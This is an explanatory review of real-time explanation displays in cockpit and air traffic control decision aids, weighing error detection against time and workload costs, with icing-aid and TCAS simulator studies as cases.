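# Real-time explanation displays for pilots and air traffic controllers: benefits and costs under time pressure

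## What explanation displays are and how to count their gains and costs

An explanation display is the part of a decision aid that shows the user why the aid has issued a warning, diagnosis or recommendation. A decision aid is a system that gives advice but leaves the decision to a person. Cockpits and air traffic control centres have had such aids for decades, and many of them give advice with little or no explanation. For example, a voice alert may instruct the pilot to climb, or a label on the controller's radar screen may start to flash. An explanation display adds the evidence behind the advice, the aid's confidence in it, the reasons for it, or the alternatives that the aid ranked lower.

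Aids are sometimes wrong, and an explanation display gives the user a better chance of noticing by showing the grounds for a piece of advice (called an advisory in aviation). But reading the explanation takes time and attention, and pilots and controllers tend to be short of both when the advisory arrives.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed regulations for artificial intelligence (AI) in November 2025 and had not yet answered public comments on them as of September 2026, as Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system meant to help crews compare options and identify uncertainty, was one of the ten finalists in a competition that the agency held that month. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, intends crews to be able to trace the software's reasoning. In a draft concept paper, EASA (2026) sorts aviation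 AI into assistance, cooperation and "advanced automation", the last of which may run with no person present. Explanation displays matter most for the first two, where a person still has to decide whether to take the advice.

### Two jobs and their clocks

A pilot is responsible for one aircraft, while a controller is responsible for many and must keep them all at least a required minimum distance from each other. A predicted loss of that distance is called a conflict. Both spend long periods monitoring and short periods making decisions, and the length of those short periods varies greatly.

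The airborne collision avoidance system is at the fast end of the range. It tracks the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates how many seconds remain until the closest approach. A traffic advisory points out the other aircraft 15 to 48 seconds before the closest approach. A resolution advisory, issued 15 to 35 seconds before it, tells the crew how to change or limit their climb or descent. The British Civil Aviation Authority's training guidance, *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)*, says pilots should start a corrective manoeuvre within 5 seconds, or within 2.5 seconds if the system reverses or strengthens its first instruction. They should do so even if a controller has told them otherwise and even if they believe there is no threat.

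The traffic advisory is a status display, which shows the detected condition and leaves the crew to work out what to do. The resolution advisory is a command display, which gives the action to take, but the crew can't see the condition behind it unless something else on the panel shows it.

Controllers get somewhat more time than pilots. Their last automated warnings come from ground-based safety nets, software that monitors surveillance data for aircraft getting too close. SESAR JU, the European partnership for air traffic research, puts the warning time at up to two minutes and expects controllers to assess the situation immediately and then act. Controllers can use evidence about the conflict in that assessment, which a pilot with a resolution advisory does not have to make.

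Diversion decisions are slower still. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) describes a diversion as a flight's failure to reach its planned destination, for instance because of a technical fault, a medical emergency or bad weather. The pilots usually have minutes to choose where to go instead, though how many depends on the fuel, the fault and the patient. Experienced crews seem to use the time available. Freeman and Cohen had 41 airline pilots fly scenarios that allowed different amounts of time for the choice. The pilots with the most flight experience diverted relatively early when time was short, and later or not at all when it was plentiful. More experienced pilots also made more effort to fill gaps in the information and test assumptions. An explanation display could help with that work when there is time for it.

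Time pressure depends on how the time needed to do a task well compares with the time available. Suppose an explanation takes four seconds to read. That is 80% of the five seconds in which a pilot must start to obey a resolution advisory, about 3% of a controller's two minutes, and less than 1% of a ten-minute diversion decision. An experiment that gives participants ten minutes cannot show what would happen in five seconds, however realistic its simulator. Other work also reduces the time available, since a controller with two minutes and eight other aircraft may have only a few seconds to give to any one of them.

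### One advisory in four forms

An invented example shows what an explanation display can add. Storms have closed a flight's destination, and an aid on board recommends another airport.

| Form | What the crew sees |
|---|---|
| Bare | Divert to Airport B, runway 27. |
| With evidence | The same, plus: 95 nautical miles; runway dry, 2,900 metres; crosswind 12 knots. |
| With confidence | The same as the bare form, plus: 85% chance of landing on the first approach. |
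| With reasons and alternatives | The same as the bare form, plus: Airport C is nearer, but its crosswind is close to the aircraft's limit. Airport D has less wind, but its runway is short for the present weight. |

When a display gives only the advice, a crew that wants to check it has to call up the weather reports and airport charts and redo much of the work. Checking an advisory against the underlying data before acting is called verification, and it is an obvious step to skip under time pressure.

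The evidence form makes a wrong input easy to catch. If the crew has just heard on the radio that the crosswind at B is now 28 knots, they can see that the display's figure of 12 is wrong. The crew still has to weigh the evidence, though, and the display doesn't show how the aid weighed it. The confidence form helps a crew decide how hard to check the recommendation. If the aid showed 55% instead of 85%, most crews would probably look for a better option. But the figure doesn't show them what to check. It also comes from the same inputs as the recommendation, so if the aid is using an old wind report, the 85% is wrong too, and the crew can't tell that from the figure.

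Reasons and alternatives show how the aid weighed its options. A crew with a sick passenger may notice that nothing on the display concerns hospitals, and that Airport C might be the better choice despite the wind. This form of explanation is the most useful for catching an aid that has solved the wrong problem, but it also takes the longest to read. A fluent reason can also make bad advice persuasive.

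### What, why and what next

Transparency is researchers' general term for how much an interface shows of an aid's state, reasons and expected results. Experiments usually compare two or more levels of it. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory, sets out a widely used three-level model for robots and other automated "agents".

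They built it on an older theory by the engineer Mica Endsley. In Endsley's account, situation awareness has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. Chen and colleagues turned these into kinds of information that an interface can supply about the agent:

- Level 1 is the what: the agent's current state, its goals and the action it proposes.
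- Level 2 is the why: its reasoning, and the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 is the what next: the outcome it predicts, the likelihood of success and the uncertainty in the prediction.

The bare diversion advisory is level 1. The crosswinds, the runway lengths and the comparison between airports are level 2, and the 85% figure is level 3.

Endsley's levels build on each other, so good projection depends on comprehension. The levels of transparency are separate, however, and Chen and colleagues do not think that an interface always needs all of them. They suggest that when a decision is urgent, the operator may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, levels 1 and 3. Sadler, Battiste and colleagues went further in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, a test of a NASA diversion planner that drew on the model. They warned that explaining the reasons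 for a proposal could do harm by delaying the decision.

The suggestion is sensible, but it was offered to illustrate the model, without experimental support. In the diversion example, a crew without level 2 would see the recommended runway and the 85%, neither of which would reveal the outdated wind report. Leaving out the explanation of why saves reading time but removes the information that best exposes a bad input. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the aid has bad inputs and whether anyone would have read the explanation in time to use it.

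Level 3 also has problems, because people are bad at reading probabilities. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, while expressing it as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, makes the fivefold change obvious. People also respond differently to a chance of failure and the matching chance of success, so "85% chance of landing" and "15% chance of a missed approach" may produce different decisions from identical data. Chen and colleagues conclude from the earlier literature that ranges and graphics tend to serve operators better than bare numerical probabilities, though they concede that the evidence is far from clear. If an experiment finds that displaying confidence helps little, the cause may therefore be the percentage format rather than the confidence information itself.

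Explanation displays could plausibly raise or lower workload, the mental demand of the task, so their net effect is hard to predict. Chen and colleagues expect workload to rise with the amount of information because the operator has more to read and process, although an aid can offset part of that by doing calculations the operator would otherwise do. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a systematic review of transparency experiments, adds the counter-argument that judging an aid may be easier with the relevant facts in view.

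### Scoring the decisions

An advisory can be right or wrong, and the operator can accept or reject it, which gives four possible outcomes. The good outcomes are accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. The older literature calls these misuse and disuse.

An operator's decisions can be summarised by the share of wrong advisories they catch and the share of correct advisories they reject. Either rate is nearly meaningless alone, because an operator can catch every error by rejecting every advisory, or avoid rejecting good advice by accepting every advisory. An explanation has helped only if operators catch more wrong advisories without rejecting too many more correct ones, or reject fewer correct advisories without catching fewer wrong ones.

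Chen and colleagues add a fifth outcome that is easy to miss in experiments, in which the operator overrides the aid's wrong advice but then chooses a wrong solution. A crew that refuses Airport B because of the crosswind and then picks the runway that is too short has detected the error but has not benefited from it. Error detection strictly means rejecting or correcting wrong advice, and a study should report which it counted.

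Costs are measured separately from gains, using decision time and workload. Decision time is the time between the advisory appearing and the operator acting. The slowest decisions matter more than the average because they are the ones that overrun the time available. Participants rate their workload on questionnaires, most often the NASA Task Load Index, which has scales such as mental demand, effort and frustration. Ratings are easy to collect, but participants give them after the event, so an overall score can hide a brief spike in workload. For that reason, some experimenters also give participants a second task and measure how much their performance on it drops, or record heart rate or pupil size.

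Eye dwell is the time a person's gaze rests on one part of the display. It is the best direct evidence of whether, and for how long, someone looked at the explanation. It can also show where that attention was taken from, since four seconds on the explanation panel are four seconds away from the instruments or the radar picture. Dwell is a poor measure of understanding, however, because a long look may mean that the person is checking carefully or that the panel is confusing.

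### Trust ratings and aids that never fail

Many experiments ask participants how much they trust the aid and report a higher score as a success. Safety requires trust calibration, the match between an operator's reliance on an aid and how often the aid is right, ideally case by case. Higher trust improves this match only where people had trusted the aid too little. Chen and colleagues state that they do not expect trust to rise with transparency. Showing more of an unreliable aid's workings should make people trust it less.

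Reliance also has to be judged case by case, because a controller can accept the right share of advisories and still accept the wrong ones. Suppose an aid gives 100 advisories, of which 80 are right. A controller who accepts them all makes 80 correct choices. A second controller has learned that the aid is right 80% of the time and accepts 80 of the 100, but has no idea which ones to refuse. The 20 refusals fall at random, on about 16 right advisories and 4 wrong ones, so this controller makes only about 68 correct choices. The second controller's reliance matches the aid's reliability on average, but the result is worse than blind acceptance if both kinds of mistake are equally serious. An explanation could in principle help controllers tell the 20 wrong advisories from the 80 right ones, but a trust questionnaire cannot detect whether it did.

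An experiment can measure how often people catch wrong advice only if some of the advice is wrong. If the aid never errs, every acceptance counts as correct, and a participant who carefully checks each advisory gets the same score as one who has stopped checking. In the NASA planner study, Sadler and colleagues found that more explanation came with higher trust and less verification. But the recommended runway was always the best one by the planner's own calculation of risk, so the study cannot show whether the drop in checking was an efficient saving of effort or the start of overreliance.

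Even a well-run experiment that includes wrong advice tends to measure error detection either imprecisely or in people who are unusually watchful. Suppose an aid errs once in 20 advisories, and 12 pilots each see 20 advisories with the explanation and 20 without. That gives 12 wrong advisories per condition. If the explanation raised the true catch rate from 40% to 60%, the experimenters would expect pilots to catch about five errors without it and seven with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. The experimenters can make the aid err more often, but then the participants learn to expect errors and become more watchful than a crew whose system has worked well for months.

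### A formula for the net value

The gains and costs come in different units, and a simple expected-value sum can bring them together. Without an explanation, the expected loss from one advisory is

e(1 − d0)L + (1 − e)f0M

Here e is the aid's error rate, d0 is the share of wrong advice that the operator rejects, and L is the loss from accepting wrong advice. The other half covers the cases in which the aid is right: f0 is the share of right advice that the operator rejects, and M is the loss from doing so. For an operator who reads the explanation, the two shares become d1 and f1, and there is an extra cost ct, where t is the number of seconds added and c the cost of each second. Subtract the second loss from the first, multiply by r, the chance that the operator reads the explanation at all, and take away k, the cost of clutter, which falls on everyone who has the display in front of them:

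**net value = r[e(d1 − d0)L − (1 − e)(f1 − f0)M − ct] − k**

In this example with invented numbers, the aid is wrong 5% of the time (e = 0.05), and the explanation raises the share of errors caught from 0.4 to 0.6. Accepting wrong advice loses 100 units and rejecting right advice loses 10. The explanation also makes people slightly more suspicious of good advice, so f rises by 0.02. Everybody reads the explanation (r = 1), which takes 4 seconds and loses 0.1 units per second. Clutter loses another 0.1 units.

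| Invented case | Errors caught | Good advice rejected | Reading time | Clutter | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | +1.00 | −0.19 | −0.40 | −0.10 | +0.31 |
| Seconds cost more (c = 0.3) | +1.00 | −0.19 | −1.20 | −0.10 | −0.49 |
| One operator in five reads it (r = 0.2, c = 0.1) | +0.20 | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.10 | −0.02 |

The explanation improves error detection by half in all three cases, which would look like a large success in an experiment. But it is worth having only in the first case, and only narrowly. If the other numbers stay the same, its net value there falls to zero once the loss per second reaches about 0.18 units or the share of readers falls to roughly a quarter.

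The display's net value also falls to zero if the aid improves to an error rate of about 3.5%. At 1%, the net value is −0.50 units per advisory, because operators spend their four seconds on advice that was nearly always right. But if each accepted error does 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, the net value at that 1% error rate rises to +1.30. Explanations therefore have the most to offer where errors are either fairly common or very harmful, and where a delay of a few seconds does little harm.

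The terms inside the brackets can also change sign. An explanation that reassures people about good advice lowers f, which turns the second term into a gain. If it makes wrong advice sound convincing, it lowers d, and the first term becomes a loss. If the share of errors caught fell from 0.4 to 0.3 in the first case of the table, the net value would drop from +0.31 to −1.19. A rise in acceptance is therefore weak evidence that an explanation helps, because it could come from a lower f, a lower d or both, and with these numbers a wrongly accepted advisory counts ten times as heavily as a wrongly rejected one.

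The formula makes three important simplifications. It treats every added second as equally harmful, but the fifth second surely matters far more after a resolution advisory than in a ten-minute decision. It assumes that rejecting wrong advice avoids the whole loss, which the fifth outcome in Chen and colleagues' scheme contradicts. It also assumes that people who skip the explanation act as if it were absent, but a panel full of reasons might reassure someone who never reads it.

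Using experimental results in this calculation can count non-readers twice. Most studies compare everyone who had the explanation on screen with everyone who did not, so the difference between the groups already reflects both readers and non-readers, and multiplying it by r would adjust for non-readers a second time. Estimating d1 and f1 for people who read the explanation requires eye tracking or a log of who opened it. Even then, the readers may be the more careful operators, who would have caught more errors anyway.

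## Icing warnings: showing evidence or confidence instead of a command

In-flight icing is a hard test for a decision aid because the pilot may have only seconds to choose between two responses that partly contradict each other. The human factors researcher Nadine Sarter ran two simulator experiments on icing decision aids, each with different colleagues. In the first, some pilots saw a diagnosis of the icing and others saw an instruction. In the second, half the pilots could see the aid's confidence in its advice rise and fall.

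### Wing stalls and tail stalls

A wing stalls when it meets the oncoming air at too steep an angle (the angle of attack). The airflow breaks away from its upper surface, and the wing loses much of its lift. Ice makes the wing stall at a much lower angle, sometimes with little warning. In an example from NASA's *A Pilot's Guide to Inflight Icing*, the ice has little effect until the angle reaches about 6 degrees. To recover from a stall, the pilot pushes the control column forward to lower the nose and usually adds power.

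The horizontal tail can stall as well. On most aircraft the weight sits ahead of the wing's lift, which tends to tip the nose down. The tail counteracts this by acting as an upside-down wing, pushing its end of the aircraft down. Ice reduces the force it can produce. Extending the flaps for landing makes a stall more likely, because it increases the force needed and steepens the angle at which the air meets the tail. If the tail stalls, the nose drops suddenly. NASA advises the pilot to pull the column back, retract the flaps and hold or reduce power.

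Mixing up the two is dangerous because pushing forward in a tail stall steepens the angle at the tail and deepens the stall, and pulling back in a wing stall does the same to the wing. According to AVweb's *Ice and Tail Stalls*, some physical signs help to tell them apart: in a tail stall, pitch control feels light and the pilot feels the shaking in the control wheel, not in the airframe. But tail stalls usually happen on approach, when the crew is busy and the aircraft is low. NASA warns that even a pilot who reacts correctly at once would probably lose a lot of height, and that recovery on final approach is unlikely.

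Most pilots will never have to choose between a wing-stall and a tail-stall recovery because very few aircraft are prone to tail stalls, as Flying's *Ice-Contaminated Tailplane Can Bring About Deadly Consequences* points out. However, a widely watched video led many pilots to treat the tail-stall recovery as the standard response to any loss of control in icing. Sarter's earlier experiment covered the harder case, in which the ice may be on either the wing or the tail.

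### An aid that uses the whole aircraft as a sensor

Most pilots detect ice by sight. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a survey that sent 6,407 questionnaires to nine regional airlines. Only 386 pilots replied, but 93% of them relied mainly on visual checks. These checks work badly for the tail, which pilots often can't see, and they depend on the pilot already having some reason to look.

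Existing sensors mostly detect the ice itself. Bragg and colleagues argued that the ice's thickness is a poor guide to its effect, because its shape and position matter too. Their proposed "smart icing system" would measure how the aircraft was flying. It would compare quantities such as speed, angle of attack and response to the controls with the values expected of an aircraft without ice, and a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) would estimate the severity of the icing from the differences. The complete system would also run the de-icing equipment, keep the aircraft away from manoeuvres that the ice had made unsafe and, if necessary, adjust the flight controls.

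In 230 simulated cases, the network's error exceeded 1% of the difference between a clean aircraft and one with a standard amount of ice in only 0.31% of the moments sampled. That result depended on an accurate model of the forces on the control surfaces, but Bragg and colleagues doubted that such accuracy would be available in practice. The simulations also put ice on both the wing and the tail every time, so they did not test whether the network could tell wing ice from tail ice. In real flight, long waves in the atmosphere can also cause errors because they can reduce an aircraft's performance in much the same way as ice, and turbulence seems to have distorted some estimates in test flights.

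A real system would therefore have made some mistakes, but its error rate was unknown. The experimenters had to choose one.

### A diagnosis or an instruction

In *Supporting Decision-Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) randomly assigned 27 commercial pilots to three groups of nine. Each pilot flew 20 instrument approaches in a motion simulator. Ice formed on the wing in eight approaches, on the tail in eight and not at all in four. One group had no aid, the second had a status display that indicated where the ice was, and the third had a command display that recommended a response. The displays were right 70% of the time. Sarter and Schroeder also varied how familiar the type of icing was, when it began and whether the autopilot was on.

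The simulator reproduced the shaking of the airframe or the controls, so pilots with an aid had something to check it against.

Both displays helped when they were right and did harm when they were wrong. Bragg and colleagues give the stall rates, without separating the two displays:

| Condition | Stall rate |
|---|---|
| No aid | 30% |
| Aid, accurate information | 18% |
| Aid, inaccurate information | 89% |

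Unaided pilots avoided a stall about 70% of the time using only their instruments and what they could feel. Pilots whose display gave wrong information had the same cues but avoided a stall only 11% of the time. If they had ignored the display, they should have done about as well as the unaided group. They evidently used it, and seem to have relied on it in place of evidence they already had.

These rates give a rough estimate of how accurate the aid would have to be to justify its place in the cockpit. With an aid that is right 70% of the time, the expected stall rate is 0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89%, or about 39%, which is worse than with no aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the stall rate without it. This estimate treats each rate as fixed, although pilots would probably trust a better aid more and check it less. It also pools two displays that did not perform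 equally.

Sarter and Schroeder found that inaccurate information hurt performance more with the command display than with the status display. It also hurt performance more when the icing was unfamiliar, which presumably means ice on the tail. They concluded that a status display may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

They measured the difference between the displays, but we can only infer its cause. One likely explanation is that a diagnosis is easier to check than a command. Suppose the status display shows ice on the tail while the pilot feels the whole airframe shaking. The two conflict, and the pilot may notice. If the command display shows only "pull back, retract flaps", the pilot has to work out that this is a response to tail ice and then check whether tail ice fits the symptoms. Few people will do that in a few seconds. Another possibility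 is that the status group had to choose a response, and choosing made them think about the symptoms. Unfamiliar icing would weaken both protections, since a pilot who doesn't know what tail ice feels like can't notice that the symptoms are wrong.

Bragg and colleagues, including Sarter, drew a more qualified conclusion from the same data. They suggested that commands may be preferable when a pilot must respond immediately, for example to a stall, even if the action is sometimes wrong. They favoured status displays when there is more time or when a wrong action would have very severe consequences. But a stall on approach is both urgent and severe, so their advice supports both kinds of display in the very case the aid was designed for. Commands are meant to save pilots the step from diagnosis to action, and the value of that depends on how many seconds it saves and how often the command is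 right. With an aid that was wrong 30% of the time, the time saved would have to be very valuable to justify using commands.

The error rate also limits the finding, because no airline would install an aid that failed in three cases out of ten. So many failures should have made the pilots unusually watchful, yet they still often followed wrong information. Pilots may be even more likely to follow an aid's errors when it rarely fails. But such an aid would easily pass the 83% mark and might prevent many more stalls than it caused.

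The experiment also did not test a command accompanied by its reasons, because each aided group had either the diagnosis or the instruction. It is therefore evidence only for replacing a command with a diagnosis. If pilots had seen "ice on tail: pull back, retract flaps", they might have used the diagnosis to check the command, or read the command and skipped the diagnosis.

### Watching the aid's confidence

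A wrong diagnosis looked exactly like a right one on the status display, and knowing the aid's overall reliability doesn't help a pilot tell them apart.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether it helps pilots to see how confident a decision aid is at each moment. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, using a neural-network aid for detecting and handling ice. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half had a continually updated display of its confidence. Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, adds that the stated overall reliability was 70% and that the display showed confidence for the current approach and the previous four.

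The pilots who saw the aid's confidence live had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. Price reports that the pilots who knew only the overall figure made about twice as many errors in the main task. They were also more likely to follow the aid when it was wrong, especially when they were busy. The pilots who saw live confidence were more likely to reverse a first response to the ice that did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more closely.

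How often pilots stalled and how often they followed wrong advice are better evidence of trust calibration than the estimates of average accuracy. The lower number of stalls also suggests that the pilots did not avoid wrong advice merely by rejecting a lot of good advice.

The reversals may be the most useful finding for emergencies. Ideally, a pilot would reject a wrong advisory before acting on it, but one with only seconds to respond will often act first. A display that makes it easier to abandon a response that isn't working can then limit the damage. Scoring only whether the pilot accepted or rejected the advice would miss this benefit.

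McGuirl and Sarter did not test a group without an aid. Their experiment shows that live confidence is better than a single reliability figure, but not that an aid with live confidence is better than no aid. This matters because an aid of the same stated reliability seems to have done more harm than good in the earlier experiment. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the current confidence value from that of its history. The current value might have been enough by itself, or the history might have taught pilots that the aid's confidence varied and was worth checking.

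### How a trend could help within seconds

The results show that pilots behaved differently with the confidence display. The rest of this paragraph is a reconstruction of how the display may have changed their behavior. During a quiet stretch of the approach, before there is anything to decide, a pilot has time to glance at the display and see that confidence is low or falling. When the warning comes, the pilot already knows how far to trust it without reading anything new, and can act at once if confidence is high or feel for the shaking first if it is low. If the first response then fails, having seen a low reading makes it easier for the pilot to believe that the diagnosis was wrong and switch.

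Icing is unusually well suited to confidence displays because there are only two main candidates. If ice is certainly on either the wing or the tail, doubt about one is evidence for the other. To illustrate how much that can help, suppose an aid diagnoses 90 icing encounters. It is right 90% of the time in the 60 encounters where it has good data, but only 30% of the time in the 30 where its data are poor. Overall, it is right in 63 of the 90, or 70%.

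| What the display shows and what the pilot does | Wrong responses out of 90 |
|---|---|
| Overall reliability only; the pilot always follows the aid | 27 |
| Correct confidence; the pilot follows at 90% and does the opposite at 30% | 15 |
| 90% in every case; the pilot always follows | 27 |
| 30% in all the poor cases and, by mistake, in half of the good ones; the pilot does the opposite at 30% | 39 |

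Correct confidence removes almost half of the errors without any improvement in the aid. The gain comes entirely from knowing which cases are which.

In the third row, the confidence is wrong because the aid doesn't detect when its data are bad. The result looks no worse than having no confidence display, but only because this imaginary pilot never checks anything. A real pilot who knew the aid was right 70% of the time might have caught some of the 27 errors by feel, but would have no reason to try if the display showed 90%. The fourth row is worse because the pilot rejects good advice when the display wrongly shows low confidence. In practice, many pilots would hesitate rather than do the opposite of what the aid advised, and would lose time.

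McGuirl and Sarter's experiment could not show either kind of damage. According to Price, they defined system confidence as "an accurate system-generated prediction of its own accuracy", so their result applies to an aid whose confidence ratings are accurate. Building such an aid is a separate problem, because an atmospheric wave that the network misclassifies as ice may also distort its confidence rating.

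### Confident errors

Even a confidence figure that is right on average can mislead people in particular cases. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each and asked whether each image contained a target. An aid displayed 75%, 50% or 25% confidence that a target was present, and these figures matched the actual share of images with targets. The students sensibly reported more targets as the aid's confidence rose.

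Students also made more false alarms when the aid was confident. On clear images that contained no target, they wrongly reported one 63% of the time when the aid was 75% confident, 26% when it was 25% confident, and 36% when they had no aid. On poor images, the false alarm rate was 81% with the confident aid and 57% without it. The aid's figures were accurate, so a quarter of the images marked 75% had no target, and on those images the high figure made students more likely to answer wrongly. The effect may be larger than it would be in a cockpit, because the students could not look at the image again and so had less to check the aid against than a pilot who can feel the controls shaking.

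Confidence displays may also help only in certain tasks. In Price's own experiment, people choosing prescription drug plans did no better with confidence information, and *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports no gain in accuracy from it in another task. Low confidence in a diagnosis of tail ice suggests fairly clearly that the ice is on the wing, but low confidence in one drug plan doesn't show which of the others is better.

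### The price in attention

McGuirl and Sarter tried to test whether their display took attention away from other work by having the pilots also watch a panel for an equipment failure, which occurred once per session. Every pilot in both groups missed it. According to Price, McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the confidence display had added no burden. Price rightly objects that the result can't support that conclusion. A task that everyone fails can't show whether one group had less attention to spare. The result does suggest that the pilots were very busy, and so that the time pressure was real.

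The drawbacks of the confidence display are therefore unknown. The stall rates include any harm it did to how pilots handled the ice, but not what they failed to notice elsewhere. The reported results for the status and command displays also cover only how pilots handled the icing, not where they looked or how hard they had to work.

A later NASA study, *Piloted Simulation to Evaluate the Utility of a Real Time Envelope Protection System*, did measure workload. Twenty-nine pilots flew the same approach and missed approach with a simulated icing failure. One group had ordinary displays, and the other also had live cues and alerts about the limits within which the iced aircraft could safely fly. The cues reduced the number of potentially hazardous upsets and had no measurable effect on workload. Pilots reported that the cues greatly improved their awareness of the danger.

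This shows that extra icing information need not overload a pilot during an approach. But a limit marked on a flight display takes less interpretation than a confidence trend, which the pilot has to combine with a diagnosis and the aircraft's behaviour. The study's results also concern cues that helped in real icing, so they do not show how much work it would take to recognise a false cue.

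## Collision alerts: explaining a command when seconds remain

Pilots in the icing experiments could check an aid against the shaking of the aircraft, but a crew that gets a collision-avoidance command in cloud has little to check it against except a small map of nearby traffic. This map is the nearest thing to an explanation display in daily airline use, though the procedure is to obey the command without checking. In simulator experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Amy Pritchett and John Hansman found that a map pilots preferred could make them less likely to follow the command.

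### What the crew sees

Airliners usually carry TCAS II (Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System). Its traffic display is a moving map seen from above, with the crew's own aircraft as a fixed triangle near the bottom and other aircraft as diamonds. A number beside each diamond gives that aircraft's height relative to the crew's own, in hundreds of feet, and an arrow appears if it is climbing or descending quickly. The diamond becomes a yellow circle during a traffic advisory and a red square during a resolution advisory. In a resolution advisory, the crew also hears a command such as "climb" and sees on the instruments which vertical speeds to avoid.

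TCAS selects a manoeuvre on the assumption that the pilot will meet the five-second limit and then pull up or push over at a quarter of g. A typical command is to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. A level aircraft needs 3.1 seconds to reach that rate, so even a textbook response takes just over eight seconds. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate their commands so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. A pilot who departs from the command therefore also disrupts the plan that the other crew is following.

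The map shows evidence for the command but not the reason for it. TCAS issues an alert when its estimate of the time remaining, based on distance and closing speed, falls below a threshold. The map shows neither the estimate nor the threshold, so the crew has to judge the closing speed by watching a symbol move. It also shows traffic from above, which draws attention to turns, although TCAS commands only climbs, descents and limits on them.

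### Better maps and less obedience

Pritchett and Hansman (1997), in *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands During Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches*, studied aircraft landing side by side on neighbouring runways. At the time, American airports could run these approaches independently in cloud only if the runways were at least 4,300 feet apart, or 3,000 feet with a special radar. Independent approaches to closer runways would allow more landings, but an aircraft that strayed could hit its neighbour within seconds.

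Pritchett and Hansman had eighteen airline pilots, with an average of 15,200 flying hours, each fly 36 approaches in a simulator with runways 4,300 feet apart. Another aircraft strayed towards them every time. The pilots received TCAS commands in two-thirds of the approaches, and in the rest they had only a traffic map and their own judgement. The experiment compared the ordinary map with an enhanced one, which added the other aircraft's approach path and a close-up of the nearest traffic. It tested each map with and without a traffic symbol on the main flight instrument.

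The pilots did not fly TCAS commands to the required standard in 155 of 382 approaches (41%). When they received no command, their manoeuvre differed from the one TCAS would have chosen in 141 of 187 approaches (75%). The commands therefore had a large effect, but one far smaller than that assumed in the system's design. Near misses, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other, were significantly rarer when pilots received and followed a command than when they received none and chose a different manoeuvre.

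Slow reactions explain only part of this. Two-thirds of the pilots' reactions came within the five seconds allowed, but 39% of those didn't match the command. Many pilots turned, and those who did were less likely to make the commanded climb or descent. The pilots seem to have reached their own conclusion and acted on it quickly, so reading time was not the main problem.

Pilots failed to follow commands significantly more often with the enhanced map than with the ordinary map, and near misses rose too. Yet they much preferred the enhanced map. For how clearly it showed the traffic, they rated the version with the extra traffic symbol 11 times as highly as the ordinary map. Seventeen of the 18 pilots praised the drawn approach path. Some said it freed them from watching how fast the other aircraft was converging, but TCAS bases its alerts on convergence.

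The enhanced map's one benefit was that pilots were less likely to break off the approach before any alert. They may have been jumpier than usual throughout, since they had reason to expect trouble on every run. Pritchett and Hansman didn't track the pilots' eyes, so the link between the drawn path and the disobedience is an inference from what pilots did and said afterwards. They also did not test any commands in the wrong direction. The closest thing to an error was an alert about an aircraft that would have passed about 1,500 feet away anyway.

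### People watch distance, TCAS watches time

Pritchett and Hansman ran a second experiment, this time without alerts, to find out what rule people use when they must decide for themselves to act. Nineteen people, eleven of them students who had never flown, kept a simulated aircraft's wings level in turbulence and pressed a button when the aircraft on the adjacent approach strayed. The runways were now 2,000 feet apart.

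On average, the participants reacted when the other aircraft was 1,346 feet to the side. In all but the fastest scenario, that distance was much the same whether the aircraft was drifting across slowly or heading straight at them. Reacting at a set distance works well against a slow intruder, but a fast one can cover that distance before anyone can get out of the way. In the fastest scenario, 95% of reactions came too late for any of the six available manoeuvres to keep the aircraft 500 feet apart.

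Adding the intruder's heading and a projection of its path over the next 15 seconds did not change the rule participants used. They may not have had time to estimate the time remaining from this information, or may not have realised how badly their rule worked.

Judging the traffic also took attention from flying. Pritchett and Hansman had told participants that keeping the wings level came first, but in heavy turbulence participants did this less well once the intruder began to turn.

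### Consonance between alert and display

Pritchett and Hansman proposed consonance as a remedy, meaning that the display leads the pilot to the same conclusion as the alert. If the system sounds an alert because an aircraft has crossed a boundary, the map should show that boundary. Dissonance occurs when the display supports a different conclusion. For example, a pilot using a distance rule sees an intruder still 1,700 feet away, hears an alert and decides that it has come too early.

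Their third experiment compared two alerting rules. The simple one triggered when the intruder was 1,350 feet to the side, close to where people had reacted on their own. The other, developed at MIT by Carpenter and Kuchar, triggered when the chance of collision reached one in a thousand even if the pilot climbed and turned away. The second rule accounted for speed, heading and bank, so its boundary on the map changed shape every second.

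Twelve people took part, none of them airline crew. They saw one of two boundaries or neither, and received alerts based on one of two rules or neither, for nine combinations in all. They were free to disagree with the alert. Any boundary shown was on the screen from the start, so they could watch the intruder approach it rather than having to read an explanation once the alert sounded.

Without alerts, participants reacted closer to the moment when the displayed rule would have triggered. Showing the basis of an alert can therefore shift people's judgement. The effect on safety was much weaker. In the fast, dangerous scenario, the MIT alert sounded about 12 seconds before the collision and the simple one about 9 seconds before. On average, participants reacted with roughly 8 to 9 seconds left whichever display they had. Correct detections rose slightly with the MIT boundary, but the difference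 did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

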